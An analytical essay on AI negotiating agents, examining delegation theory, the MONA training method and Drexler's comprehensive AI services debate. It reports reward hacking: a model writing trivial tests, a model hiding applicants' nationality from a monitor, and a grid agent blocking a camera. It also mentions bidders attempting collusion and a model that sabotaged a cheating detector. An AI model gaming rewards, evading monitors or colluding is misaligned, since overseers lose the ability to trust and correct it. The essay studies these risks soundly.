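Under the Bellman equation, a principal should give the agent an accurate value for the future. But if the other side can see the mandate and reacts to it, the principal may do better with an inaccurate value.

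Schelling explains why. A buyer would pay $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. Paying more would then be worse for him than not buying, so the seller has to take $16,000 or find another buyer. An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. If a board has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors can't meet again for months, a seller who knows this faces the same choice.

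In the 43/63 sale, a seller with a persistent goal might refuse a final offer of 45 for the sake of later sales. An agent with no authority to go below 55 also refuses, even if it has no interest in later sales. A buyer who knows about the limit and has a budget of 63 pays 55. If the buyer's budget is only 53, the sale falls through. Schelling warns that every such commitment risks demanding more than the other side can give.

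Economists later worked out how far a principal should distort an agent's incentives. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study owners who compete through hired managers. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than that output earns the firm. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 13 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Now let firm A's owner add a bonus of 3 per unit to the manager's objective:

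| Manager's bonus | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A pays 3 per unit, and B knows | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A pays 3 per unit, and B doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both pay 2.4 per unit, and both know | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The profits leave out the bonus, which the owner can recover through a lower salary. Firm A gains because B's manager sees that A will produce much more and cuts output. In the third row, B's manager doesn't cut output, so A's extra output only lowers the price. In the bottom row, both owners choose their best bonus in response to the other's, and both would be better off if neither could pay one. When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find the opposite distortion, with managers receiving less than the marginal profit.

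Visible mandates can also help both sides. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that if everyone knows the contracts, delegation can turn any *Pareto optimal* outcome, one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, into the only equilibrium. To see how a published mandate can help, suppose two firms will meet once, and each can be honest or bluff, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from before. Each publishes the same instruction to its agent: be honest if the other side's published instruction matches this one, and otherwise bluff. A firm that publishes anything else earns at most 1 instead of 3. Honesty therefore survives a single meeting between agents that care only about that meeting, whereas in the repeated version it survived only if the firms were patient enough.

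All of this fails if a principal can publish one mandate and give the agent another. A supplier can't easily check that a company's program is running on the instructions it was shown, or that nobody will change them in an hour. Schelling's messenger was convincing because nobody could reach him in time to change his instructions. A program can receive new instructions in a second, so the supplier would need some other assurance, such as a contract with penalties or an outside auditor.

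### Whose reputation it is

Schelling also describes an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. After a car accident, a private citizen's threat to sue over a small sum isn't very convincing, because the case would cost more than it is worth. An insurance company can make the same threat credibly, since it has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later accidents. The citizen may never have another accident, but hiring an agent with a continuing interest gives them an advantage in this settlement.

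This is the best case for an agent with a persistent goal that the principal doesn't have. But the long-run interest belongs to the insurance company, not the employee who handles the claim. The company can tell its staff to sue whenever an offer falls below a certain figure, and the threat is just as credible if the employee retires tomorrow. A negotiating program could take the employee's place. The citizen would be hiring a company with a long-run interest, and the program would need only the company's instruction, not a persistent goal of its own.

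The same holds for the monopolist in the chain-store game. Episode-bounded branch managers will fight rivals if head office credits them for each price war with slightly more than the 1 it costs. The rivals watch what the firm does and have no reason to care what its managers want.

A firm can own a reputation in this way only if the other side knows which agents belong to it and expects them all to follow the same policy. Replacing the software can break that expectation. In Anthropic's market, a seller's agent got $2.68 more on average for the same item when it ran on the stronger model. Suppliers who had learned how hard a company bargains would have to learn it again after an upgrade, even if the company's instructions stayed the same.

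### Short steps and a far-sighted overseer

Researchers have tested a similar division of labour in training AI systems, with the aim of making them safer. Reinforcement learning often leads to *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus mainly on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and a human checking each step might see nothing wrong. For example, a purchasing agent whose reward counts price cuts but not price rises could agree to a price of 60 this spring so that it can report a cut to 50 next spring.

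Their method, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), removes the incentive for such plans. Ordinary training adjusts each action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it according to its own reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets this score by judging how much the action will help later, without seeing its consequences. The approval score plays the same role as the credit of 35. The purchasing agent would gain nothing from paying 60 in spring unless the overseer thought it a good idea.

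Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code earned a high reward but did badly on hidden tests. With MONA it earned less reward and wrote better code.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA it did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
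- A simple program on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the game when a box went in. It could block the camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data of one version that the program cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA, when it did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

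MONA also worked fairly well with a poor overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of random error to the approval scores in the grid game, they could still find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating, though it had to be longer than one step. But cheating returned in the loan task when they calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the outcome, because the agent learned to send its hidden signal to the frozen copy. A principal would run a similar risk by simulating next month's sale to a returning buyer and paying the agent the simulated profit.

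They also built a test much closer to bargaining, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with the higher limit in half of them. Under MONA, a step was one whole auction, so training rewarded an agent for adapting its bids during an auction but not for anything it might gain in the next one. As expected, the agents bid up gradually to their limits. The researchers thought that agents trained on the whole series would learn to take turns winning for a penny, at the auctioneer's expense. Those agents tried this, and some signalled their limits by opening at 0.0001 or 0.01, but they never settled into it and ended up bidding to their limits too. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training set-up, so the test doesn't show whether agents could have earned more with the longer objective.

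Farquhar and colleagues say that, almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA will earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts until they saw how well it worked. An overseer who thought the move was a blunder would have scored it badly, and the agent would not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose reward hacks people can still mostly detect and fix.

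In a negotiation, the principal's credit has the same limitation. It can cover familiar benefits such as returning customers and a reputation for firmness. It is much less likely to cover a strategy like the one Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaping agent discovered, which kept its opponent cooperating for a while before gradually exploiting it. A principal who hadn't thought of that plan would have no reason to reward its early stages. If such strategies work in real bargaining, they would give an agent with its own long-run objective its largest advantage over a well-instructed one, and the principal would understand the agent's behavior least when it used them.

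An overseer's judgement is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the exact approval scores in the grid game with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would work with proper training.

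### Honeywell's suppliers

Companies already use negotiating agents on a large scale, in an arrangement similar to the one described here. Pactum sells agents that bargain with suppliers on behalf of large corporations. Its *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports that Honeywell has completed more than 2,500 negotiations this way, covering about $500 million of spending. The agents negotiate payment terms, rebates and discounts on individual items. 80% of the suppliers contacted took part, and one negotiation saved $65,000 without involving Honeywell's buyers. These are the vendor's own figures.

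According to Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026), the client's procurement team sets the price thresholds, range of acceptable terms, policies for each category of goods and negotiating strategy before any conversation starts. The agents draw on supplier history and past results and respond to what each supplier says, so they have cross-episode memory and adapt within a negotiation. They also work too fast for anyone to guide each move. Pactum says they can run 10,000 negotiations at once, and the quickest took 87 seconds.

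The client also decides what a relationship is worth, but mostly by choosing which suppliers the agents deal with. Experienced buyers still handle exceptions and negotiations that depend on a relationship. The agents handle what Fortune (2021) calls the "long tail", the contracts too small for a big company's negotiators to bother with. Many of these suppliers had never negotiated with the client, so less goodwill was at risk. Retailers can do the same. The supply-chain association ASCM reports that Walmart's negotiating chatbot, which works within precise limits on what the company will concede, reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average.

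These companies keep the agents away from the deals where the long run matters most. The Honeywell case shows that agents working within a principal's limits can do useful business with thousands of repeat suppliers. But Honeywell's buyers handle the negotiations in important relationships themselves, so the case doesn't show that a principal can put the value of such a relationship into a mandate and trust the agent to act on it.

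The arrangement also gives up most of the advantage of a bound delegate. Pactum's agents immediately pass anything outside their limits to a person. This protects the client from a bad limit, but a supplier who knows about it has less reason to treat the agent's final offer as final, since someone with more authority can continue the conversation.

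## Whether the argument for AI services confuses the two

Honeywell's purchasing agents look much like what Drexler had in mind. They respond to each supplier within limits the company sets, and building them did not require a program with goals of its own. But an arrangement that works for small contracts may not work for bargaining in general. Whether Drexler's argument extends that far depends largely on what counts as an agent, and both he and his critics use the word in more than one sense.

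### Drexler's argument, step by step

Drexler considers two reasons people give for expecting AGI agents. One is that AI systems that improve themselves will almost unavoidably turn into such agents. He replies that automated research can improve AI technology without any single system rewriting itself. The other is that the agents would be too valuable for anyone to resist building, which is the reason that matters for bargaining. His answer to it runs roughly as follows:

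- People value AI systems for the tasks they perform.
- Practical tasks have limits of scope and time, or people can easily set such limits.
- A system can apply any amount of intelligence to a limited task.
- Systems that perform limited tasks can therefore jointly supply whatever an open-ended agent could.
- Where competition rewards speed, people can hand over the fast decisions and keep the slow ones.
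- So competition gives people little reason to build open-ended agents.

He grants that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will encourage some people to build agents with open-ended goals. He writes that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are more powerful motives, but that they "do not in themselves call for such agents."

The claim about intelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People often use it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that such a machine might equally have no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it. He adds that developers constantly compare versions of a system on tasks with limited time and resources and keep the versions that do best,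 so however intelligent the systems become, they are still selected for doing limited tasks well.

The limits have to cover the means as well as the goal. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but that converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve that goal. An agent told only to get the highest possible price for one bicycle has an episode-bounded objective but still has a reason to spend a month investigating the buyer. A ten-turn limit and a fixed computing budget would remove that reason.

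The claim that services can jointly supply whatever an agent could is partly true by definition. Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS effectively means the same as the "general" in AGI, so anyone who proposes a task that services can't do has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. To refute him, a critic therefore has to show that systems with limited tasks would negotiate worse, or less efficiently, than an agent with open-ended goals, since just naming a hard task such as negotiation isn't enough.

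His examples of fast decisions are guiding missiles and trading on financial markets, where the slower side loses. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, and it may be unclear what counts as success. He argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from, quickly if necessary. The chosen strategy can still include instant responses. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for immediate retaliation. A mandate can work the same way. A principal takes time to decide that the agent may go down to 45 and should hold firm against a supplier that stalls, and the agent decides within seconds whether this supplier is stalling.

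### Can a fixed program negotiate?

Drexler doesn't discuss bargaining, but he uses the word "negotiate" when arguing that AI services need not conspire against the people they serve. He writes that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt their behaviour to suit another agent's purpose.

A frozen language model can still change its behaviour during a negotiation, because its input includes everything the other side has said so far. Drexler also describes AI services as fixed, stable software, which a critic might take to mean that they can't bargain. His remark about fixed functions is true of a program that answers one question without seeing how anyone responds, and such a program couldn't bargain.

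This also makes his reassurance about conspiracies weaker for bargaining. He lists conditions that make collusion easier, such as having a few similar participants make repeated decisions that everyone can see. Two copies of the same model bargaining over ten turns meet all of these. His remedy is to use many different systems, have each make a single decision, and hide most of what the others do. That suits a panel of AI advisers checking each other's answers, but two negotiators have to see each other's offers.

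A principal can still limit the time in which the agents can collude. Farquhar and colleagues did this by training bidders on one auction at a time, so the bidders had nothing to gain from letting a rival win.

### Where "agent" changes its meaning

The objection from bargaining is that AI services will negotiate badly, so principals who want good deals will buy agents. Its premises are that a good negotiator has to act on its own and change its approach as the other side responds, that anything that does so is an agent, and that AI services are not agents.

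The second and third sentences are both plausible, but only because "agent" means something different in each. In the second it means a system that chooses its own actions in response to events, and in the third it means a system with open-ended goals of its own. If "agent" has the same meaning in both, one of the sentences has to be given up. A self-driving car chooses its own actions, and Drexler explicitly counts stable, task-focused agents of this kind among the services. A program can also change its offers in response to a buyer without having any open-ended goal.

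| What "agent" can mean | Example | Needed to adapt within one negotiation? | Can it be a service in Drexler's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its actions in response to events | A seller that holds at 57 because the buyer keeps moving | Yes | Yes |
| Carries information from one job to the next | A purchasing program with notes on a supplier | No | Yes |
| Accepts less in this job to gain in a later one | A seller that takes 47 to keep a customer | No | Probably, if a client sets the goal and its limits |
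| Modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals | The AGI agent | No | No |

"Autonomous" is ambiguous in the same way. The Claude agents in Anthropic's office market were autonomous in that they closed deals without asking anyone, but the employees had told them what to buy and sell. "Strategy" is also ambiguous. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for responding to whatever the other side does, so holding at 57 is part of one. For Drexler, it would be a tactical decision of the sort he expects people to hand over. A critic who says that bargaining is strategic may therefore not disagree with a defender who says that people will keep strategic decisions.

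Drexler's own examples include tasks with an opponent, since traders react to one another and a missile's target tries to escape. He also mentions missiles as an exception to the rule that service-providing systems avoid destroying themselves. A missile can adapt to every turn its target makes without having any goal that extends past the impact.

Apart from the wordplay, there is a testable prediction that an agent with lasting goals will beat one without them in a single deal. None of the bargaining evidence supports it. The trained buyers and sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* and the extorter in Weis and colleagues' experiment all learned from rewards that covered a single negotiation or game.

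Drexler's use of "agent" can also mislead. The AGI agent he argues against is general, opaque and self-modifying, and has open-ended goals. He may be right that nobody needs all of these properties together, but that doesn't show that nobody needs any one of them. A program that manages a single supplier account for five years, and accepts a loss this spring to do better later, has a goal that persists across negotiations, but it need not be general or modify itself.

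Such a program isn't a counterexample to Drexler's claim either, since a five-year goal is still bounded in his sense. An account manager with a five-year mandate counts as safe under his distinction, but is far-sighted in that the objective extends beyond the current deal to the next.

### What a defence of services has to add

A defender of AI services can reply that bargaining is no counterexample, because an agent can adapt to an opponent within a limited task. That reply is enough for a sale between strangers who will never meet again. When the parties do meet again, or others hear about the deal, the reply doesn't rule out that a persistent goal would help, even though adapting to an opponent doesn't require one.

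To reach that conclusion, the defender must also claim that an agent working on one deal at a time can capture the gains from later deals if it has a record of the past and its principal sets a value for the situation each deal leaves behind. The Bellman equation guarantees this when the values are correct, so in practice the claim depends on whether anyone can set them correctly.

The claim is strongest for many similar deals, where an error in the value assigned to one customer does little harm. It is weaker when circumstances change faster than anyone updates the values, and it fails when the best plan is one the principal would never have thought of. A company that keeps human negotiators for its important relationships, as Honeywell does, leaves the long-run interest with the principal, but it also concedes that a service given such values might handle those relationships badly.

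Drexler does explain who would look after long-term interests. He lists the jobs that surround any service, such as asking users what they want, monitoring quality, gathering data across tasks and upgrading the software. He argues that each of these jobs is also limited. In a purchasing department, one service could keep the price history, another could estimate the value of a good relationship with each supplier, and a third could check whether that estimate still fits. The lasting interest would belong to the company. Drexler expects human organisations to pursue long-term aims such as acquiring resources, and to use services that have no such aims.

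The estimating service then has a great deal of influence, and its training matters. Suppose that a company's present policy earns 20 per customer and the service could propose one of two changes. One would earn 35, but the company would accept it only 20% of the time because it is unfamiliar. The other would earn 25, and the company would accept it 90% of the time. If the service's reward is whatever the company ends up earning, its expected reward is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 20 = 23 for proposing the better plan and 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 20 = 24.5 for proposing the weaker one. The service will therefore propose the weaker plan, or exaggerate the merits of the better one until the company accepts it.

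Drexler proposes optimising advice for the result it would have if the client followed it. The comparison is then 35 against 25, and the service gains nothing by being persuasive. He concedes that competition between vendors may undermine this. If clients choose the adviser whose advice they enjoy most, the market will reward appealing advice even if each adviser's training doesn't.

A principal who doesn't want to put a price on each customer relationship can give the agent a longer mandate. How much of the relationships' value this captures depends on the principal's patience. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the first two years contain 92% of the value of a steady, endless income, so an agent with a two-year mandate has almost as much reason to look after customers as one with no time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, two years contain only 21% of the value and five years 45%.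 The principal would then have to renew the mandate early or credit the agent for the customers it leaves behind. Otherwise the agent has a reason to extract as much as it can from every customer in the final month.

### Whether people stay in charge of the long run

Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, broadly agrees with one of its main predictions, that services will replace people at most mentally difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he objects that services face a trade-off, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

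Part of the difficulty is that many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo gives the example of writing his essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while constantly revising it. He doubts that one service could understand the ideas and another do the writing. He adds that AI systems trained on a whole task at once were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed separately.

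Whether this matters for bargaining depends on where the work is divided. Separating the estimate of a buyer's limit from the choice of the next offer would probably make an LLM agent perform worse, because it does both in the same stretch of text. Dividing the work between one deal and the next is better, since a short file can hold much of what matters for later deals: the price, any promises, and how the other side behaved. Drexler argues that real tasks tend to fall into clusters with limited information passing between them. Routine purchasing seems to fit this description, but a partnership doesn't when this year's price concession makes up for last year's late delivery and both sides remember the phone call about it.

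Ngo also argued that people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so a single system that could learn new tasks would be more efficient than many specialised ones. This argument has held up better than Drexler's expectation of highly specialised systems. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what a single system that generalised across all human knowledge would mean. Developers now sell language models that translate, write code and haggle, and users adapt them to a job with a few sentences of instructions.

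But generality doesn't give a model a single purpose. Claude bargained for both buyers and sellers in Anthropic's market, as 69 separate agents with different instructions. If it had brought one set of its own goals to every conversation, it would have been useless to at least one side in many of them. The evidence since 2019 has gone against Drexler on how many systems would supply the services, but it goes against him much less clearly on whether those systems need lasting goals.

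Ngo also worries that companies will replace people for the sake of efficiency. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice, or on another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

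Companies face two different pressures. The first is to turn tools into agents that act, because a program that only suggests the next offer needs a person to send it, and a company with thousands of suppliers can't spare the people. This pressure is strong and companies have already acted on it, but it only leads them to give an agent authority to sign. The second is to stop having people decide what the agent is for. Reviewing the value of 2,000 supplier relationships for ten minutes each, four times a year, would take about 1,300 hours, which is less than one employee's working year, so a large company would save very little by ending those reviews.

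The saving is larger if the reviews add nothing, or if waiting for them is expensive. Drexler still expects senior people to keep their authority, because the risks of handing over decisions grow and the benefits shrink as the decisions become more senior. That argument is persuasive for a chief executive, who has good reason to want to keep the job, but less so for a purchasing manager whose superiors compare this quarter's costs with a competitor's.

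### Whether training on long tasks leaves lasting goals behind

In a trained system, a developer may not be able to choose an agent's bargaining skill and the span of its goals separately, although this section has so far treated them as separate choices. To get a negotiator that handles a supplier well over a year, a developer will probably train it on simulated years. That training might produce a general concern for the future, which the negotiator then brings to a sale where its principal wanted only the best price today. Ngo similarly argues that developers may get general AI by training agents in simulated worlds, much as evolution and experience trained people. He writes that even if developers then sold those agents as services, the agents wouldn't be bounded in the way Drexler predicts.

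Drexler replies that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals. He thinks that even a system that learned an unlimited range of limited tasks would not naturally acquire anything like a person's life goals. He also argues that strong optimisation favours safety. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, training that rewards a limited task and penalises computation should remove planning that doesn't help with the task, including any planning for world domination.

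How strongly training does this depends on the length of the task. In the returning-buyer example, a high price earns 10 and leaves a 50% chance of another visit, while a low price earns 7 and leaves an 80% chance. Suppose sellers are trained on runs that stop after a set number of sales to the same buyer, or earlier if the buyer leaves. A seller whose goal ends with the run charges the high price at the last possible sale. A seller whose goal has no end date always charges the low price, because it values the buyer's later visits even though the training doesn't count them.

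| Most sales in a training run | Average total if the goal ends with the run | Average total if the goal has no end date | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| 3 | 19 | 17.1 | 10% |
| 6 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 32.9 | 32.6 | 0.8% |

Training on single sales puts heavy pressure against a goal that persists across sales, because a seller with such a goal earns 30% less than it could. Training on runs of up to twelve sales puts almost no pressure against it. Drexler's point about optimisation therefore holds for the negotiators that need the least oversight, and it applies less as developers train for the far-sightedness that makes a persistent goal valuable. The table may overstate the pressure, because Carlsmith worries that a model that understands it is in training could behave as if its goal ended when it was supposed to.

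The penalty on computing that Drexler recommends would add only a little pressure here, since always charging the low price takes no more computation than switching to a higher one at the end. A developer could instead announce the final sale in every run and give it extra weight. The sellers would learn to respect the end of their mandate, but they would also learn to raise the price on a loyal customer when the relationship is about to end.

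Even if the pressure against lasting goals is weak, training won't necessarily produce them, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Agents trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method didn't learn to plan several steps of cheating, while Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaping agent learned to treat early games as preparation for later ones. Researchers now also deliberately reward early episodes for much later results, as in *Don't Lose the Thread*.

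Two other results are weak evidence of lasting goals. Claude's cooperation in the last round of Affonso's games may reflect a preference for cooperating for its own sake, which a principal might welcome. The model that sabotaged a cheating detector is closer to the evidence a critic of the argument needs, but its developers had built it to cheat.

None of these experiments compares sellers that differ only in the length of their training runs. A direct test would train one group on single sales and another on simulated years, then instruct both to get the best price today from a buyer who is about to emigrate. If the second group still took 47 when it could get 55, long training would have produced a tendency that the instruction didn't remove. Until someone runs that test, the objection is a serious possibility with little direct evidence.

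Drexler also argues that if training goes wrong, developers can go back to an earlier version of the system, which they will have kept, and repeat the training with different tasks. He adds that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it again from experience. For example, a seller trained on simulated years could show which customers are worth keeping, and a second seller, trained on single sales, could receive that knowledge as credits. These remedies require developers to notice the problem. Drexler expects large surprises to follow smaller ones that attentive researchers will have studied. But a seller that is slightly too kind to customers is a small surprise that developers are unlikely to investigate, because its sales figures look normal and its customers are happy.

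### No bright line

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents, or between agents and non-agents. He thinks that somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see it done. Ngo adds that people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers would lean towards building agents even if another approach were equally good. Drexler claims that the practical incentives to build agents are weak, but they could still exist, and people could also build agents for other reasons.

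Even if many systems fall between them, a translation program is different from a self-modifying system with unlimited goals. Critics would therefore go too far if they said that the admission lets him call every successful product a service and never be wrong. The admission is more damaging to his claim about incentives, because a company decides whether to make its existing service slightly more independent and never has to choose between a service and an AGI agent.

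A purchasing department might start with an agent that buys paper once, under a fixed mandate. It then lets the agent keep notes, because notes lower the price. It extends the mandate to a year so that the agent will stop annoying good suppliers, and later lets the agent decide which suppliers are good. Eventually it lets the agent revise the value of each relationship, because the person doing this was always two months behind. Each step could pay for itself. The agent was adaptive from the start, and its objective began to cover later deals when the department extended the mandate to a year, but it would be hard to say that the agent became dangerous at that point.

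Drexler's definition of a service as a task performed for a client gives a better test. He says that the idea of a goal fits better when a system's actions serve no outside client. The test is therefore whether the department could still tell the agent to stop protecting a supplier and have it comply, not how long the agent's mandate lasts or how well it reads suppliers. A company could gradually lose this control in practice, without deciding to give it up, if only the agent knew what the relationships were worth. The department could still give the order, but it couldn't tell whether the order was a mistake.

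His description of current practice can also conflict with his advice about what to build. He presents the services model as both, and considers it fortunate that the two agree, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down. They agree in routine purchasing, where a limited mandate costs little and works well. But where a relationship is valuable, hard to price and quick to change, an agent with its own long-run objective might earn more. If so, limiting its mandate would reduce profit, and a company would need some other reason to do it.
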